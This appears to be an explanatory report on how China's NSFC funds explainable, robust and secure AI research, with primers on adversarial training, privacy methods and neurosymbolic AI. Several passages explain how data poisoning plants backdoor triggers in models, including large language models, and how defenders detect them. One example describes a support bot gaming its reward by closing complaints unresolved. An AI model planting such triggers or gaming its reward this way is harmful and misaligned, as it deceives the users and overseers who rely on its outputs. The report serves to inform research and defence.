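# National Natural Science Foundation of China grants for explainable, robust and trustworthy AI

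## How China's National Natural Science Foundation gives grants

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the Chinese state agency that funds basic research through competitive grants. It describes itself as the country's main source of funding for basic research, and it supports work across the natural sciences, engineering, medicine and management, including AI. Since 2020, the NSFC has issued several calls for research on AI systems whose decisions people can understand, or that keep working when given strange or hostile inputs. A few calls mention security or alignment (making a model act in accordance with intended goals and values).

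These calls follow the same rules as grants for chemistry or geology. Much of what looks peculiar about them, such as who applies, why so few people can, and why a direction is worded as it is, comes from those rules and has little to do with AI.

### The agency and its overseers

In the early 1980s, according to the Macau University of Science and Technology's page *NSFC Project Introduction*, 89 members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote to the Communist Party's Central Committee and to the State Council, China's cabinet, proposing a national foundation modelled on foreign ones. The State Council approved the foundation, the NSFC, on 14 February 1986. The NSFC answered directly to the State Council until 2018, when it came under the management of the Ministry of Science and Technology. The NSFC says it "kept its due independence in operation".

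That independence has limits. Under the State Council's *国家自然科学基金条例* (2024), the regulations in force since 1 January 2025, the science ministry coordinates and inspects the NSFC's work, the finance ministry supervises its budget and evaluates its performance, and state auditors check the spending. Article 2 puts the fund's work under the centralised leadership of the Party. The NSFC's *关于2026年度国家自然科学基金项目申请与结题等有关事项的通告* (2026), the notice that announced the 2026 application round, describes the agency as working under the Central Science and Technology Commission, the Party's top body for science policy.

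Nine scientific departments do the NSFC's daily work. The two relevant here are the information sciences department, which covers AI and computer science, and the interdisciplinary department, which runs the research plan on explainable AI. AI calls are a small part of the NSFC's work. In 2025 it supported 58,800 projects with 37.07 billion yuan, according to its director, Dou Xiankang, in *NSFC supports nearly 59,000 science projects with over $5 billion in funding* (Li, 2026).

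### From guideline to final report

The NSFC announces every call for grant applications in a guideline. One annual guide covers the standing classes of grant, and separate guidelines cover research plans and one-off calls. The NSFC must publish the annual guide at least 30 days before applications open. In 2026 it published the guide on 19 January, as Huanqiu's *推出7项改革!2026年度国家自然科学基金项目指南出炉* (2026) reported, and took most applications between 1 and 20 March.

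Guidelines for targeted calls have a fairly fixed layout, and the one for the explainable AI plan is typical. The NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025), available in a translation from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, opens with the plan's scientific objectives and core scientific problems. It then gives a numbered list of research directions, the principles of selection, the planned number and size of grants, and the application rules. Applicants must state at the start of the application which direction their project fits. The NSFC turns away applications that do not meet the guideline's requirements, so a sentence or two under a direction can determine whether a line of safety research is eligible.

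The NSFC takes suggestions from scientists when it writes its guidelines. In October 2026 it invited them to suggest directions for the 2027 guideline of another research plan, on intelligent software, and gave them about two weeks. ScienceNet's *基金委征集1个重大研究计划2027年度项目指南建议* (2026) reprints the notice, which required each suggestion to show what it would contribute to the plan's core problems and why a breakthrough was feasible. A safety direction in a guideline may therefore come from a government priority or from a suggestion that a professor emailed to the NSFC.

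Researchers apply through a host institution registered with the NSFC, normally the university or institute that employs them. The host checks that the application is truthful and complete, submits it, and later supervises the spending. A host that neglects these duties can lose its status for up to five years, which gives research offices a reason to be strict. Peking University (2026) required applicants to enter their applications in the NSFC's system by noon on 4 March, sixteen days before the NSFC's own deadline. In *2024年度国家自然科学基金项目申请集中接收与受理情况分析*, Yang, Hao and colleagues (2024) counted 384,564 applications from 2,485 hosts in the main 2024 round, 26% more than a year earlier. The NSFC has since told hosts not to mobilise their entire staff to apply in order to raise numbers. It also forbids applications written directly by generative AI, though applicants may use such tools to track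 the literature if they check the output and declare the use.

The NSFC then has 45 days for a formal check, which very few applications fail (1,441 in the 2024 round). For peer review, it picks at least three experts at random from its pool, and they assess the proposal in writing for scientific value, originality, social impact and feasibility. Proposals that do well go to a panel. For general projects, the standard type of grant, the panel votes by secret ballot, and a proposal needs votes from more than half of the experts present. These rules are in the NSFC's *国家自然科学基金面上项目管理办法* (2026), which it revised in December 2025 and issued in March 2026.

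The agency's staff may not use their own scientific views as grounds for overruling reviewers. Applicants can appeal against a rejection, but not because they disagree with a reviewer's academic judgement. The rules put experts in control, but people lobby the reviewers, a habit that Chinese scientists call 打招呼, roughly "putting in a word". A campaign against it is among the seven reforms that the NSFC announced with the 2026 guide.

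Article 15 of the regulations lets the NSFC use only written review, or only a panel, when national economic or social needs or other special circumstances prompt an ad hoc request for projects. The NSFC can then move quickly on a subject like generative AI, but proposals go through one less round of scrutiny.

A grant winner has 20 days to turn the proposal into a project plan. Once the NSFC approves the plan, it is the basis for payments, annual progress reports and the final check. A project leader needs permission to make a major change to the research, and risks losing the grant by changing direction without it. This constrains AI researchers because their field moves so fast. For example, a team funded to explain image classifiers cannot switch to language models two years later without permission.

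The final report is due within 60 days of the end of the grant, and the NSFC publishes it after accepting the project as complete. Most projects from the 2026 round start on 1 January 2027, so a four-year grant runs to the end of 2030 and its final report is due in early 2031. For recent AI calls, guidelines and award lists are therefore usually available long before any official account of results.

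### The classes of grant

The useful question to ask about each class is who chooses the topic.

In a general project (面上项目), the researcher chooses the topic. For example, they could propose to study deceptive behaviour in language models even if no guideline mentions it. The grant usually lasts four years, and its stated purposes include keeping the disciplines in balance. Applicants need a senior academic title, a doctorate or two senior recommenders, so this class is open to far more people than the targeted calls.

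Applicants for young scientist grants also choose their own topics. The NSFC now sorts these grants into classes C, B and A, in rising order of seniority. Class B was formerly the Excellent Young Scientists fund, and class A the Distinguished Young Scholars fund. Class C grants last three years and are meant to teach people to run their own projects. Under the NSFC's *国家自然科学基金青年科学基金项目（C类）管理办法* (2026), men must be under 35 at the start of the year they apply. The NSFC expected to add about 12,000 young scientist grants in 2026, an increase of more than 50%, according to Li's *China to boost youth science funding by over 50% in 2026* (2026). The interdisciplinary department also began accepting class C applications that year, according to a university summary, *2026年国家自然科学基金项目申请新政策新要求* (2026).

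Key projects (重点项目) are larger standing grants, and the NSFC's information sciences department has more influence over their subjects. It publishes a template that researchers can use to propose topics. A person can lead only one key project at a time, and applications also count towards that limit.

Major projects (重大项目) are larger still. They bring several disciplines together on a problem that the NSFC considers important for science or for the country's economic, social or security needs. Proposed topics must first compete for selection. According to ScienceNet's *基金委征集2027年信息科学领域重大项目立项建议* (2026), in the information sciences department up to three senior researchers propose a field, the department forwards the best proposals to its expert advisory committee, and the committee votes. The department writes a guideline only after this vote.

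A major research plan (重大研究计划) is a cluster of separate grants that serve one scientific goal over several years. According to ScienceNet's *基金委交叉科学部征集2027年度重大类型项目立项建议* (2026), the foundation's interdisciplinary department asked for ideas for new plans that would run from 2028 to 2035, with 200 million yuan each. The foundation issues a guideline for each plan most years, offering up to three sizes of grant. Cultivation projects (培育项目) are small and exploratory. Key support projects (重点支持项目) go to teams that already have good results in a direction that matters to the plan's goals. Integration projects (集成项目) are the largest and, in the explainable AI plan, go to directions with significant practical value and a solid research base. Applicants for any of these need a senior title, so postdoctoral researchers cannot lead one. NYU Shanghai's *2026 NSFC Major Research Plan* (2026) lists 17 plans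 with open calls that year, including those on explainable AI, batteries, coastlines and RNA drugs.

Special projects (专项项目) come from one-off calls on topics the NSFC considers timely. In late 2024 the information sciences department posted two such calls within a month, one on the frontiers of data science and AI and one on the theory of the metaverse. A special call is fairly good evidence of what the department found pressing in a given year, but weaker evidence of a lasting commitment.

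Original exploration projects (原创探索计划项目) are for ideas that ordinary review would probably reject because they are too risky or too far from what experts agree on. They come in two forms. In the first, the applicant picks any topic and finds two recommenders, who must be either eminent professors or NSFC officials, one of them a department head. In the second, the NSFC issues a guideline and the applicant needs no recommender. Both forms start with a pre-application. The NSFC (2026) accepted recommended proposals at any time from 24 February that year. Grants for recommended proposals usually last one to three years.

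The NSFC is also piloting a bolder version, the major non-consensus project. In *国家自然科学基金委员会信息科学部关于征集2026年度重大非共识项目立项建议的通告* (2026), the NSFC's information sciences department asks for projects so disputed among specialists that they could hardly win funding through the regular route. The department names no topics, but several kinds of alignment research might qualify.

### Application codes and the limit on grants

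Each application has codes that identify its discipline and help the NSFC match it to reviewers. F06 is artificial intelligence and F02 is computer science, both in the information sciences department. Applicants should choose a four-digit subcode where they can. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024) treat AI as a separate discipline in *2018~2023年国家自然科学基金人工智能学科人才项目申请及资助综述*, their review of young scientist and other talent grants under F06.

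Codes that begin with T belong to the interdisciplinary department. They are T01 for matter science, T02 for intelligence science and smart manufacturing, T03 for life science and health, T04 for convergence science and T05, new in 2026, for scientific tools. Applicants to the explainable AI plan must enter T01 as the handling code rather than T02, perhaps because the plan heavily emphasizes uses in physics, chemistry and materials. They then list up to five ordinary application codes to describe the content, and F06 can be one of them. A count of the NSFC's AI grants that includes only those handled by the information sciences department will therefore miss this plan.

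The NSFC's annual guide, *2026年度国家自然科学基金项目指南（上册）* (2026), sets strict limits on how many grants a person may apply for or hold. A researcher with a senior title may have at most two pending applications and running grants combined, whether as leader or main participant. For a researcher without a senior title, the limit is one as leader and two as participant. Nobody may file two applications of the same type in one year, with a few exceptions. Anyone who won a general project last year must skip a year before applying for another. A researcher can receive each class of young scientist grant only once, apart from extensions of class A.

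Most classes described above count towards the limit of two, including special projects that last more than a year. Original exploration projects count only after the award, and non-consensus and integration projects never count. For example, a professor who leads a general project and is a main participant in a colleague's key project, both with years to run, cannot apply for a cultivation or key support grant on explainable AI. The professor can still apply for an integration grant, the largest in the plan. The limit spreads small and medium grants over many people, while the exemption for integration projects lets established groups add a large one.

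The science ministry runs separate, mission-driven AI programmes. NYU Shanghai's *2026 National Science and Technology Major Program on “Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence”* (2026) shows that project leaders face limits that apply jointly to these programmes and some NSFC grants.

### The technical vocabulary

Guidelines use a small stock of technical terms and rarely define them.

Explainability (可解释性) is how far people can understand why a model gives the output it gives. If a bank's model refuses a loan and the loan officer can find out that a short employment record was the deciding factor, the model is explainable in the everyday sense. English speakers often separate this from "interpretability", which tends to mean understanding a model's inner workings, but the Chinese word covers both. For the same research plan, the Georgetown translation uses "explainable" and NYU Shanghai's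 list uses "interpretable".

Robustness (鲁棒性, from the sound of "robust") is how well a model keeps working when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or deliberately altered. A driving system that learned on sunny roads and still finds the lane in fog is robust in this sense. In guidelines, the word can also describe work with no obvious bearing on AI safety. For example, one direction in the 2025 call is to make the geometric grids that engineers use for physical simulations more robust.

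Three further terms describe attacks. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a model err, often so slightly that the change would not matter to a person. For example, a few stickers on a stop sign can make a car's camera system read it as a speed limit sign. Data poisoning is tampering with the data from which a model learns. A spammer might slip thousands of adverts into the "good" emails used to train a filter, so that the filter later lets adverts through. A backdoor is a hidden trigger inside a model that otherwise behaves normally. For example, a face-recognition lock might work properly except that it opens for anyone wearing one particular pair of glasses. Attackers can plant backdoors by poisoning the data, so researchers often study the two together.

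Privacy-preserving learning means training a model without exposing the personal records it learns from. For example, a phone keyboard can get better at guessing the next word if each phone sends back only small adjustments to the model while the messages stay on the phone. This protects the people whose data is used but does little to make the model behave well.

Alignment (对齐) concerns what a system is trying to do. A customer-service bot rewarded for closing complaints quickly may learn to close them without resolving them. It can pursue this wrong goal even if nobody has attacked it, it works reliably on every input, and an engineer understands exactly why it behaves as it does. A call for explainable and robust AI can therefore fund much good work without addressing alignment.

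### The two meanings of anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both "safety" and "security". Roughly, safety is about a system causing harm by accident or through its own behaviour, and security is about somebody attacking or misusing it. AI researchers who write in English have built partly separate fields around the two words. When Chinese funders request research on the *anquan* of large models in a guideline, they could mean safety, security or both.

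Official texts use *anquan* to mean both safety and security, without distinguishing between them. One sentence in Article 34 of the regulations uses it for the safe management of research activities and again for national security. The 2026 annual guide lists biological *anquan* and information *anquan* as examples of "science and technology *anquan*". Information *anquan* normally means keeping data and networks secure, while biological *anquan* covers both laboratory leaks and deliberate misuse of a pathogen. In April 2025, the information sciences department's website carried a headline about Chinese scholars' progress in the *anquan* of large language models. The headline could refer to work on hackers who extract private data from a model or on a model that gives dangerous advice to an honest user.

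*Anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", so the translation affects what a guideline appears to fund. Always translating it as "safety" makes the NSFC seem to spend heavily on the problems that worry alignment researchers, when part of that money goes to defences against intruders, while always using "security" hides work on harmful model behaviour from English readers. Neighbouring words usually show which is meant. "Attack", "defence", "encryption" and "privacy" suggest security, while "controllable", "values" and "alignment" suggest safety. Where a research direction lists both kinds of words, the meaning depends on the projects applicants propose, and only the titles of the winning grants show how they interpreted it.

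## The 2020 explainability call and the research plan's first rounds, 2022 to 2024

In April 2020, the NSFC's information sciences department offered grants for a theory of AI that could handle "complex objects" (复杂对象), such as the Earth's geological record or the burning of coal, and produce results people could explain. The department used the guideline form of the original exploration grant, which is meant for ideas that ordinary review would probably reject. Two years later, the interdisciplinary department opened a much larger research plan with explainability in its name. Both departments started from the same complaint about deep learning but funded different remedies.

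### The 2020 call on complex objects

In the NSFC's guideline for the call, *2020年度国家自然科学基金指南引导类原创探索* (2020), the department credited deep learning and big data with a third wave of AI, typified by the Go program AlphaGo, but objected that nobody could explain what deep neural networks do. It hoped to address this by combining AI with mathematics, physics and chemistry, particularly complexity science and multiscale analysis. Complexity science is the study of systems whose overall behaviour is hard to predict from their parts, such as weather or traffic. Multiscale analysis means describing a system at several levels of size and working out how the levels affect each other.

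A fluidised bed, a reactor in which gas blows upwards through solid particles, is a good example of the kind of system the department had in mind. Physicists can describe how gas flows round a single particle, and engineers can measure the average flow through the whole reactor. Between these two scales, the particles bunch into clusters that largely determine how well the reactor works. The clusters form because gas tends to take the easiest path up while particles tend to settle as low as they can, and neither tendency fully dominates. Li Jinghai, a chemical engineer who was the NSFC's director in 2020, had built a theory on such compromises between competing tendencies. The department used the theory's vocabulary when it asked applicants to study how mechanisms at the "mesoscale" (介尺度), the intermediate scale, compete and settle into balance.

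An ordinary network trained on a furnace's sensor readings finds whatever patterns predict the output, and an engineer cannot tell which physical process a given prediction depends on. The department wanted models with the underlying logic and physical meaning built in. One part of such a model might represent heat transfer inside a cluster of particles and another the flow between clusters, so the network would only have to learn the unknown links between them. This would make the model more explainable, because an engineer could look for the faulty part if a prediction went wrong.

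The department divided the work into three directions. "Complex data perception" covered adding prior knowledge to the data through labels that reflect physical laws and the layout of events in space and time. "Complex system construction" covered building the learning model by separating the scales and coupling them again. "Intelligent analysis of complex behaviour" covered studying when a model's behaviour is stable and when it changes abruptly. The work on abrupt changes bears most clearly on safety, because a model in a power station is dangerous if it can fail suddenly after performing well for months.

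The approach suits problems with known physics. It is hard to see how it would explain a credit model or a chatbot, because no known laws or equations describe loan applicants or the meaning of a sentence. The department took its own examples from the national science agenda. They were Deep-time Digital Earth, which is a large geological data programme, and the cleaner use of coal and oil.

Applicants first sent a pre-application of at most 2,000 characters. According to the NSFC's review of the department's work in 2020, 145 pre-applications led to six projects recommended for funding, a success rate of about 4%, compared with nearly 17% for general projects in the same department that year. The guideline had allowed for up to ten projects of one to three years. Four places were left unfilled, apparently because the reviewers found too few proposals convincing. The review does not name the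 six projects.

### The diagnosis behind the explainable AI plan

By then, senior Chinese AI researchers commonly complained about deep learning. In May 2019, Tsinghua University announced a basic research programme on "third-generation AI". Xinhua's *Chinese university aims to bring trust, resilience to next-generation AI* (2019) reports how Zhang Bo, the director of Tsinghua's AI institute, described the first two generations. He said the first followed rules written by experts and could not learn, while the second learns from data but is weak in explainability and robustness. As an example of this weakness, Xinhua described an AI system that mistakes a sloth for a racing car after unnoticeable changes to the photo.

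The next year, Zhang, Zhu and Su (2020) argued in *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Towards third-generation AI") that each of the two earlier kinds of AI captures only one side of the human mind, and that researchers would have to combine them to get AI that is explainable and robust. The NSFC had supported their work with a grant.

A separate state programme proposed a different solution to much the same problems. Its draft guide, *科技创新 2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目 2020 年度第一批项目申报指南建议*, lists neural networks' dependence on labelled samples, poor robustness, poor explainability and low energy efficiency, and proposes new networks modelled on circuits in the brain.

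The NSFC identified similar problems when it opened the explainable AI plan in 2022. Its *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2022年度项目指南* (2022) describes deep learning as hard to explain, easily fooled by adversarial examples, dependent on large amounts of data and computing power, and short of theory. The foundation wanted to open up the "black box" and develop a common set of methods for speech, images and video. It also gave a national motive, which it has repeated in later rounds. The English translation of the 2023 guideline, *Notice on the Release of the “Guide to the 2023 Annual Projects”* (2023), describes this motive as supporting "China's leading position in the new round of international competition" in science and technology. Preventing accidents or misuse is not among the plan's stated aims.

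The NSFC set three core scientific problems for the plan and kept them in its 2026 guideline. One is to find out why deep learning works. Researchers would study how a model depends on its hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training, such as the number of layers. They would also develop theories of approximation (which patterns a network of a given size can represent), generalisation (how far the network's error on new data will exceed its error on the training data) and convergence (whether training will settle on a good solution, and how soon).

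Another core problem is to build AI methods that combine rules with learning, so that they are accurate and explainable, work in many fields and don't need large amounts of labelled data. The remaining problem is to apply the new methods in science, with open databases and libraries of physical models.

"Explainable" therefore has at least two senses in the plan. A theorem about how a network's error shrinks as the training data grow helps to explain deep learning as a technique, but it doesn't explain to a refused loan applicant why a particular model made that decision. Much of the funded mathematics is about the technique in general. In 2022, the first three directions for cultivation projects, the plan's small grants, were the theory of what networks can represent, the dynamics of training, and the use of machine learning with differential equations.

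The other adjective in the plan's name, 可通用 ("generalizable"), means only that one method should work in several fields and on several kinds of data. It can also mislead, because 通用, according to a note in the NSFC translation, appears in the Chinese term for artificial general intelligence.

An expert steering group (指导专家组) and a management group bring the projects together through a yearly meeting of grant holders and occasional workshops, which project leaders must attend. Leaders must also promise to follow the plan's rules on sharing data and to look for ways their projects can support one another. The guidelines do not name the steering group's members, but the research directions suggest that applied mathematicians and computational physicists strongly influenced them. In 2022, for example, the NSFC wanted work on the connection between encoder–decoder methods, in which a network compresses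 its input and then rebuilds it, and the Mori–Zwanzig method, a technique from statistical physics for describing a large system through a few of its variables.

### The security direction in three guidelines

In each of the first three rounds, one of the NSFC's directions for cultivation projects was on *anquan*. The NSFC rewrote that direction's title and contents every year.

The 2022 version, "secure and reliable next-generation AI" (安全可靠的下一代人工智能), was the broadest. It covered the privacy of training data, three kinds of attack (adversarial examples, data poisoning and backdoors), and ordinary unreliability, such as errors caused by noisy data or by inputs unlike anything in the training set. It also covered basing decisions on causes rather than correlations. Suppose a hospital uses its portable X-ray machine mainly for patients too ill to move. A model may learn to recognise images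 from that machine and classify the patients as sick, which would produce errors at a hospital that uses portable machines for everybody. A model that relied on signs of the disease itself would still work there.

In *关于发布可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划2023年度项目指南的通告* (2023), the NSFC changed the direction to "privacy-preserving machine learning methods". Most of it concerned encryption, and one clause covered both adversarial examples and backdoors. In its 2024 guideline, the NSFC changed the direction to "security problems of AI" (人工智能的安全性问题), which could equally mean "safety problems of AI". It also added methods for evaluating and rating the fairness and reliability of data and models, including large models.

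| Subject in the security direction | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adversarial examples | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Backdoors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data poisoning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Noisy or unfamiliar data, causal reasoning | Yes | No | No |
| Machine learning frameworks that interfere with models | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ratings of fairness and reliability | No | No | Yes |

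Some of what the NSFC dropped in 2023 survived in its direction on the theory of deep learning, to which it added the "robustness and stability theory" of several kinds of network that year. Mathematicians could still get grants to study why networks fail on noisy inputs, but there were fewer places to apply for engineers with practical fixes.

The line on machine learning frameworks is hard to interpret. In the English translation, the NSFC asks for frameworks for "model interference, sabotage, and control methods". The Chinese more naturally means methods by which frameworks could interfere with, damage or take control of models. A framework is the software engineers use to build a model, and a flaw or hidden function in it could compromise every model built with it. PyTorch and TensorFlow, for example, both come from American companies, so a Chinese funder may worry about them, although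 the NSFC gave no reason. In either reading, "control" has little to do with keeping an AI system under human control.

The NSFC did not define fairness or reliability in 2024. A common test of fairness compares errors between groups. A hiring model that accepts 80 of every 100 qualified men but only 60 of every 100 qualified women fails this test. A common test of reliability is calibration, which requires about 90% of the answers that a model gives with 90% confidence to be right. The two tests can conflict, because when a larger share of one group is qualified, no imperfect model can be equally well calibrated for both groups and also have the same rates of wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection for both. Anyone who designs a rating has to decide which test matters more, and there is no mathematical answer to that question.

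In 2024, the NSFC also opened a separate direction on the basic problems of large models, including scaling laws (how performance improves with size), the sudden appearance of new abilities, and why models do better when they write out their reasoning step by step. This work could help people understand chatbots, but through a general theory of large models. The 2024 guideline contains 对齐, the Chinese word for alignment, but there it means matching different kinds of data, such as a caption with the right part of a picture.

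In 2022, security research had a direction among both the cultivation projects and the key support projects, which get nearly four times as much money. The key support direction was for a new framework for privacy-preserving deep learning. The NSFC offered no key support direction on privacy or security in 2023 or 2024. Between 2022 and 2024, the cultivation list grew from six directions to eleven, while the planned number of cultivation grants stayed between 20 and 30. The NSFC sets no quota for each direction, but an even split would have given security three or four cultivation projects in 2022 and about two in 2024.

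### Adversarial training

Defences against adversarial examples are the most constant request in these directions apart from privacy and backdoors. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which engineers create such examples during training and teach the model to handle them correctly. Mathematically, this is a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

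Here $x$ is an input such as a photo, $y$ is its correct label, and $\theta$ is the set of model weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the model's answer is. The attacker picks the change $\delta$ to the photo that makes the loss as large as possible without altering any pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The engineer chooses $\theta$ to make the average ($\mathbb{E}$) of these worst-case losses as small as possible.

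Suppose a model must tell cats from dogs. In each photo, 100 pixels of fur texture have the value 0.1 for a cat and −0.1 for a dog. Another number is 1 for pointed ears and −1 for floppy ears, and judging by the ears alone is correct for 95% of animals. One candidate model adds up the texture pixels and answers "cat" if the total is above zero, while the other uses only the ears. An attacker may change any number by up to 0.2.

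On untouched photos, the texture model makes no mistakes. A cat scores 100 × 0.1 = 10. But an attacker can subtract 0.2 from every pixel, which turns each 0.1 into −0.1 and the total into −10, so the model labels every cat a dog. Adding 0.2 to every pixel makes it label every dog a cat. Against the ears model, the attacker can only move a 1 to 0.8, which doesn't change the answer, so that model is wrong 5% of the time with or without an attack.

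An engineer therefore picks the texture model to minimise errors on ordinary photos (0% against 5%), or the ear model to minimise worst-case errors (5% against 100%). Choosing the ear model lowers accuracy on ordinary photos by five points, and real models built to minimise worst-case errors usually lose some accuracy there too.

A real network has too many weights to compare candidates one by one, and nobody can find the worst $\delta$ exactly, so the computer approximates both. It calculates how the loss depends on each pixel, moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, trims any change larger than $\varepsilon$, and repeats this perhaps ten times. Then it adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered photo. With ten attack steps, each round of training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual.

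Because the search can miss the worst $\delta$, a model that withstands current attacks may fail against a stronger one later. Some researchers instead try to prove an upper limit on the damage, but the guarantees tend to weaken as networks and permitted changes get larger. A deeper problem is that $\varepsilon$ covers only the kind of change the engineer thought of. A model trained to withstand faint noise may still fail when somebody rotates the picture or puts a sticker on it. For language models, it is not clear what a small change would be, since adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

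### Poisoned data and backdoors

An attacker who cannot reach a finished model may still be able to reach its training data. Crude poisoning makes the model worse at everything, so the engineers will probably notice it, but a backdoor is harder to spot. Suppose a company trains a road-sign classifier on 10,000 photos, and an attacker has added a small yellow square to the stop signs in 100 of them and labelled those photos "speed limit". The square always appears with that label, so the model learns the connection like any other pattern. The model still passes all the company's tests because none of them include a yellow square.

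In 2023 and 2024, the NSFC asked for "analysis, attack, defense, and repair methods", so grant holders may develop attacks as well as defences. This is normal in security research, because there is little reason to trust a defence that nobody has tested with attacks.

Defenders can look for a backdoor in the training data, in the model or in the inputs the model receives once it is in use. To check the data, they run all the photos labelled "speed limit" through the trained model and compare the activity in its inner layers. The doctored stop signs produce a different pattern from real speed limit signs because the model relies on different features to give them the same label. The photos therefore form two clusters, and the smaller one is suspect.

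Defenders who have the model but not the data can try to reconstruct the trigger. For each possible answer, they search for the smallest change that would make the model give that answer for every photo. If most answers require changes to about 300 pixels and "speed limit" requires only 12, somebody has probably planted a trigger. Defenders can also check incoming photos by blending each one with several unrelated pictures. The answer for an ordinary photo will change from blend to blend, while a trigger tends to force the same answer every time.

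Defenders usually repair a backdoored model by training it further on clean data, often after removing neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs and might respond only to the trigger. They cannot be sure that this removes the backdoor completely.

All these methods depend on the backdoor looking unusual, and an attacker who knows them can try to make it look ordinary. The defender also needs either clean data or access to the model's inner workings, and a firm that uses somebody else's model over the internet may have neither. Large language models are harder still to defend because they are trained on more text than anyone could inspect, a trigger can be a phrase or a topic, and a computer cannot check every possible answer when an answer can be any paragraph.

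### Learning from private data

These guidelines give more technical detail on privacy than on any other part of security. The simplest technique is federated learning, which lets a phone keyboard learn from messages that never leave the phone. Hospitals can train a shared model in the same way, each sending its changes to the model's weights to a central server. The server averages the changes, giving more influence to hospitals with more records. If a hospital with 1,000 records would raise a certain weight by 0.4 and one with 3,000 records would raise it by 0.8, the server raises it by (1,000 × 0.4 + 3,000 × 0.8) / 4,000 = 0.7.

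The records stay in the hospitals, but the changes can still reveal information about them, and researchers have reconstructed training images from such changes. Secure multi-party computation, which the NSFC named in 2023, prevents some of this leakage. For example, two hospitals can agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its figure and the other subtracts from its own. The server sees two numbers that are meaningless individually but add up to the correct total. With only two hospitals, each could work out the other's figure from the total, so the method needs more participants.

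Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, which protects the data from the owner of the computer that processes them. In a toy version, the data's owner encrypts a number by cubing it and keeping the remainder after division by 33. The number 2 becomes 8, and 4 becomes 31. A cloud company that sees only 8 and 31 multiplies them to get 248, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 17. The owner decrypts this by raising 17 to the seventh power and taking the remainder after division by 33, which gives 8, the product of 2 and 4.

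Anyone could break this toy scheme, and it handles only multiplication. *Fully* homomorphic encryption also handles addition, which is enough in principle for any calculation. A neural network consists mostly of additions and multiplications, so a hospital could send an encrypted scan to a company's model and receive an encrypted diagnosis that only the hospital can read. This is hard in practice because encrypted numbers take up far more memory than plain ones and the calculations are slow. In the usual schemes, each multiplication adds to a small random error, which the computer must clear with a slow procedure before it ruins the result.

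This explains some of the wording in the 2022 key support direction. The NSFC wanted privacy-preserving deep learning that uses fully homomorphic encryption with low memory use, frameworks for several parties to compute together, and efficient ways to model data from different sources. It also wanted a method for publishing data that meets the anonymisation standard in China's Personal Information Protection Law while reducing the model's accuracy by no more than 1%. The 1% limit is the only numerical target for privacy or security in the three guidelines.

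The law treats data as anonymous only if nobody can identify a particular person from them or restore the original information. Deleting names does not meet this standard, because a date of birth, sex and postcode together can single out many people. Publishers can make details less precise or add random noise, but a model trained on the altered data is usually less accurate, especially for people with rare conditions, who are also the easiest to identify.

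The 2023 direction added zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A company could use one to show that a diagnosis came from the model a regulator had approved, while keeping the model secret.

Federated learning and encryption cannot stop a finished model from repeating a patient's record that it memorised in training, and they may even help an attacker. Finding poisoned examples normally requires looking at the training data, which the server never sees in federated learning. A dishonest participant can send back changes that plant a backdoor, and secure computation then hides who sent them. The NSFC did not say why it put backdoors under privacy in 2023, but the way privacy methods can hide backdoors is a good technical reason to study the two together.

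### Joining rules to learning

The plan's other route to explainability is to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, the older kind that applies explicit rules to facts. Zhang and his colleagues at Tsinghua proposed a similar approach in 2020. In 2022 and 2023 the NSFC had a cultivation direction on AI driven by both data and knowledge, which was meant to overcome the "bottleneck" of unexplainable networks. It covered methods for representing knowledge and reasoning with it, merging knowledge from different sources, and feeding knowledge into pre-trained models.

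Adding two handwritten digits is a simple case. A network assigns probabilities to the possible digits in each image, and a rule that needs no training adds the digits up. Say the network gives the first image a 60% chance of being a 3 and a 40% chance of being an 8, and the second a 90% chance of being a 5 and a 10% chance of being a 6. The most likely total is 3 + 5 = 8, with a probability of 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%, followed by 8 + 5 = 13, with 36%.

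The system then receives the correct total, 8. Of the four possible pairs, only 3 and 5 fit, so training raises the network's probability of a 3 for the first image and a 5 for the second. The network learns to recognise digits more accurately without a label on either image, which is how rules can reduce the need for labelled data. The system's answer also comes with a true explanation, that it classified the images as a 3 and a 5 and added them, because the rule produced the total. Explanations that engineers construct afterwards for an ordinary network are often guesses about what happened inside it.

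Researchers can also build a rule into training by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the model's output breaks the rule, for instance when the predicted amounts of substances after a chemical reaction do not add up to the amounts before it. This fits the plan's emphasis on science, where many rules are known and exact. The penalty only discourages violations, so a model may still break the rule on unfamiliar inputs.

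The explanation does not cover what happens inside the network. In the digits example, a user learns that the system took the first image for a 3, but not why. An adversarial example could make the network mistake an 8 for a 3, and the rule would then add the wrong numbers. Someone also has to supply the rules, which is easy for arithmetic but hard for most of what people want from AI. This is one reason the first generation of rule-based systems stalled. Large language models, which now dominate the field, owe most of their progress to more data, computing power and training, and contain few hand-written rules.

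The NSFC nevertheless increased its commitment to this approach. In 2024 it removed the direction from the cultivation list and placed a version of it first among the key support projects, under the title "next-generation AI methods". Applicants had to combine logical reasoning, knowledge and rules in an explainable framework that works across fields, develop new network designs for images and molecular structures, and test the results on real data. None of the directions in the first three rounds was specifically about interpreting the inner workings of an already trained large model. A team with that aim could apply under the theory of large models or, from 2024, under an "open" direction for new algorithms and models related to the plan's subject.

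## The research plan's 2025 and 2026 rounds

On 24 January 2025, the NSFC published a guideline for the explainable AI plan that listed no research direction on security. For the previous three years, the plan had offered small grants for work on privacy, adversarial examples and backdoors. The NSFC did not restore that direction in 2026. The plan's stated objectives hardly changed. In both 2025 and 2026, they open with the poor robustness and explainability of deep learning, in almost the same words as in 2022.

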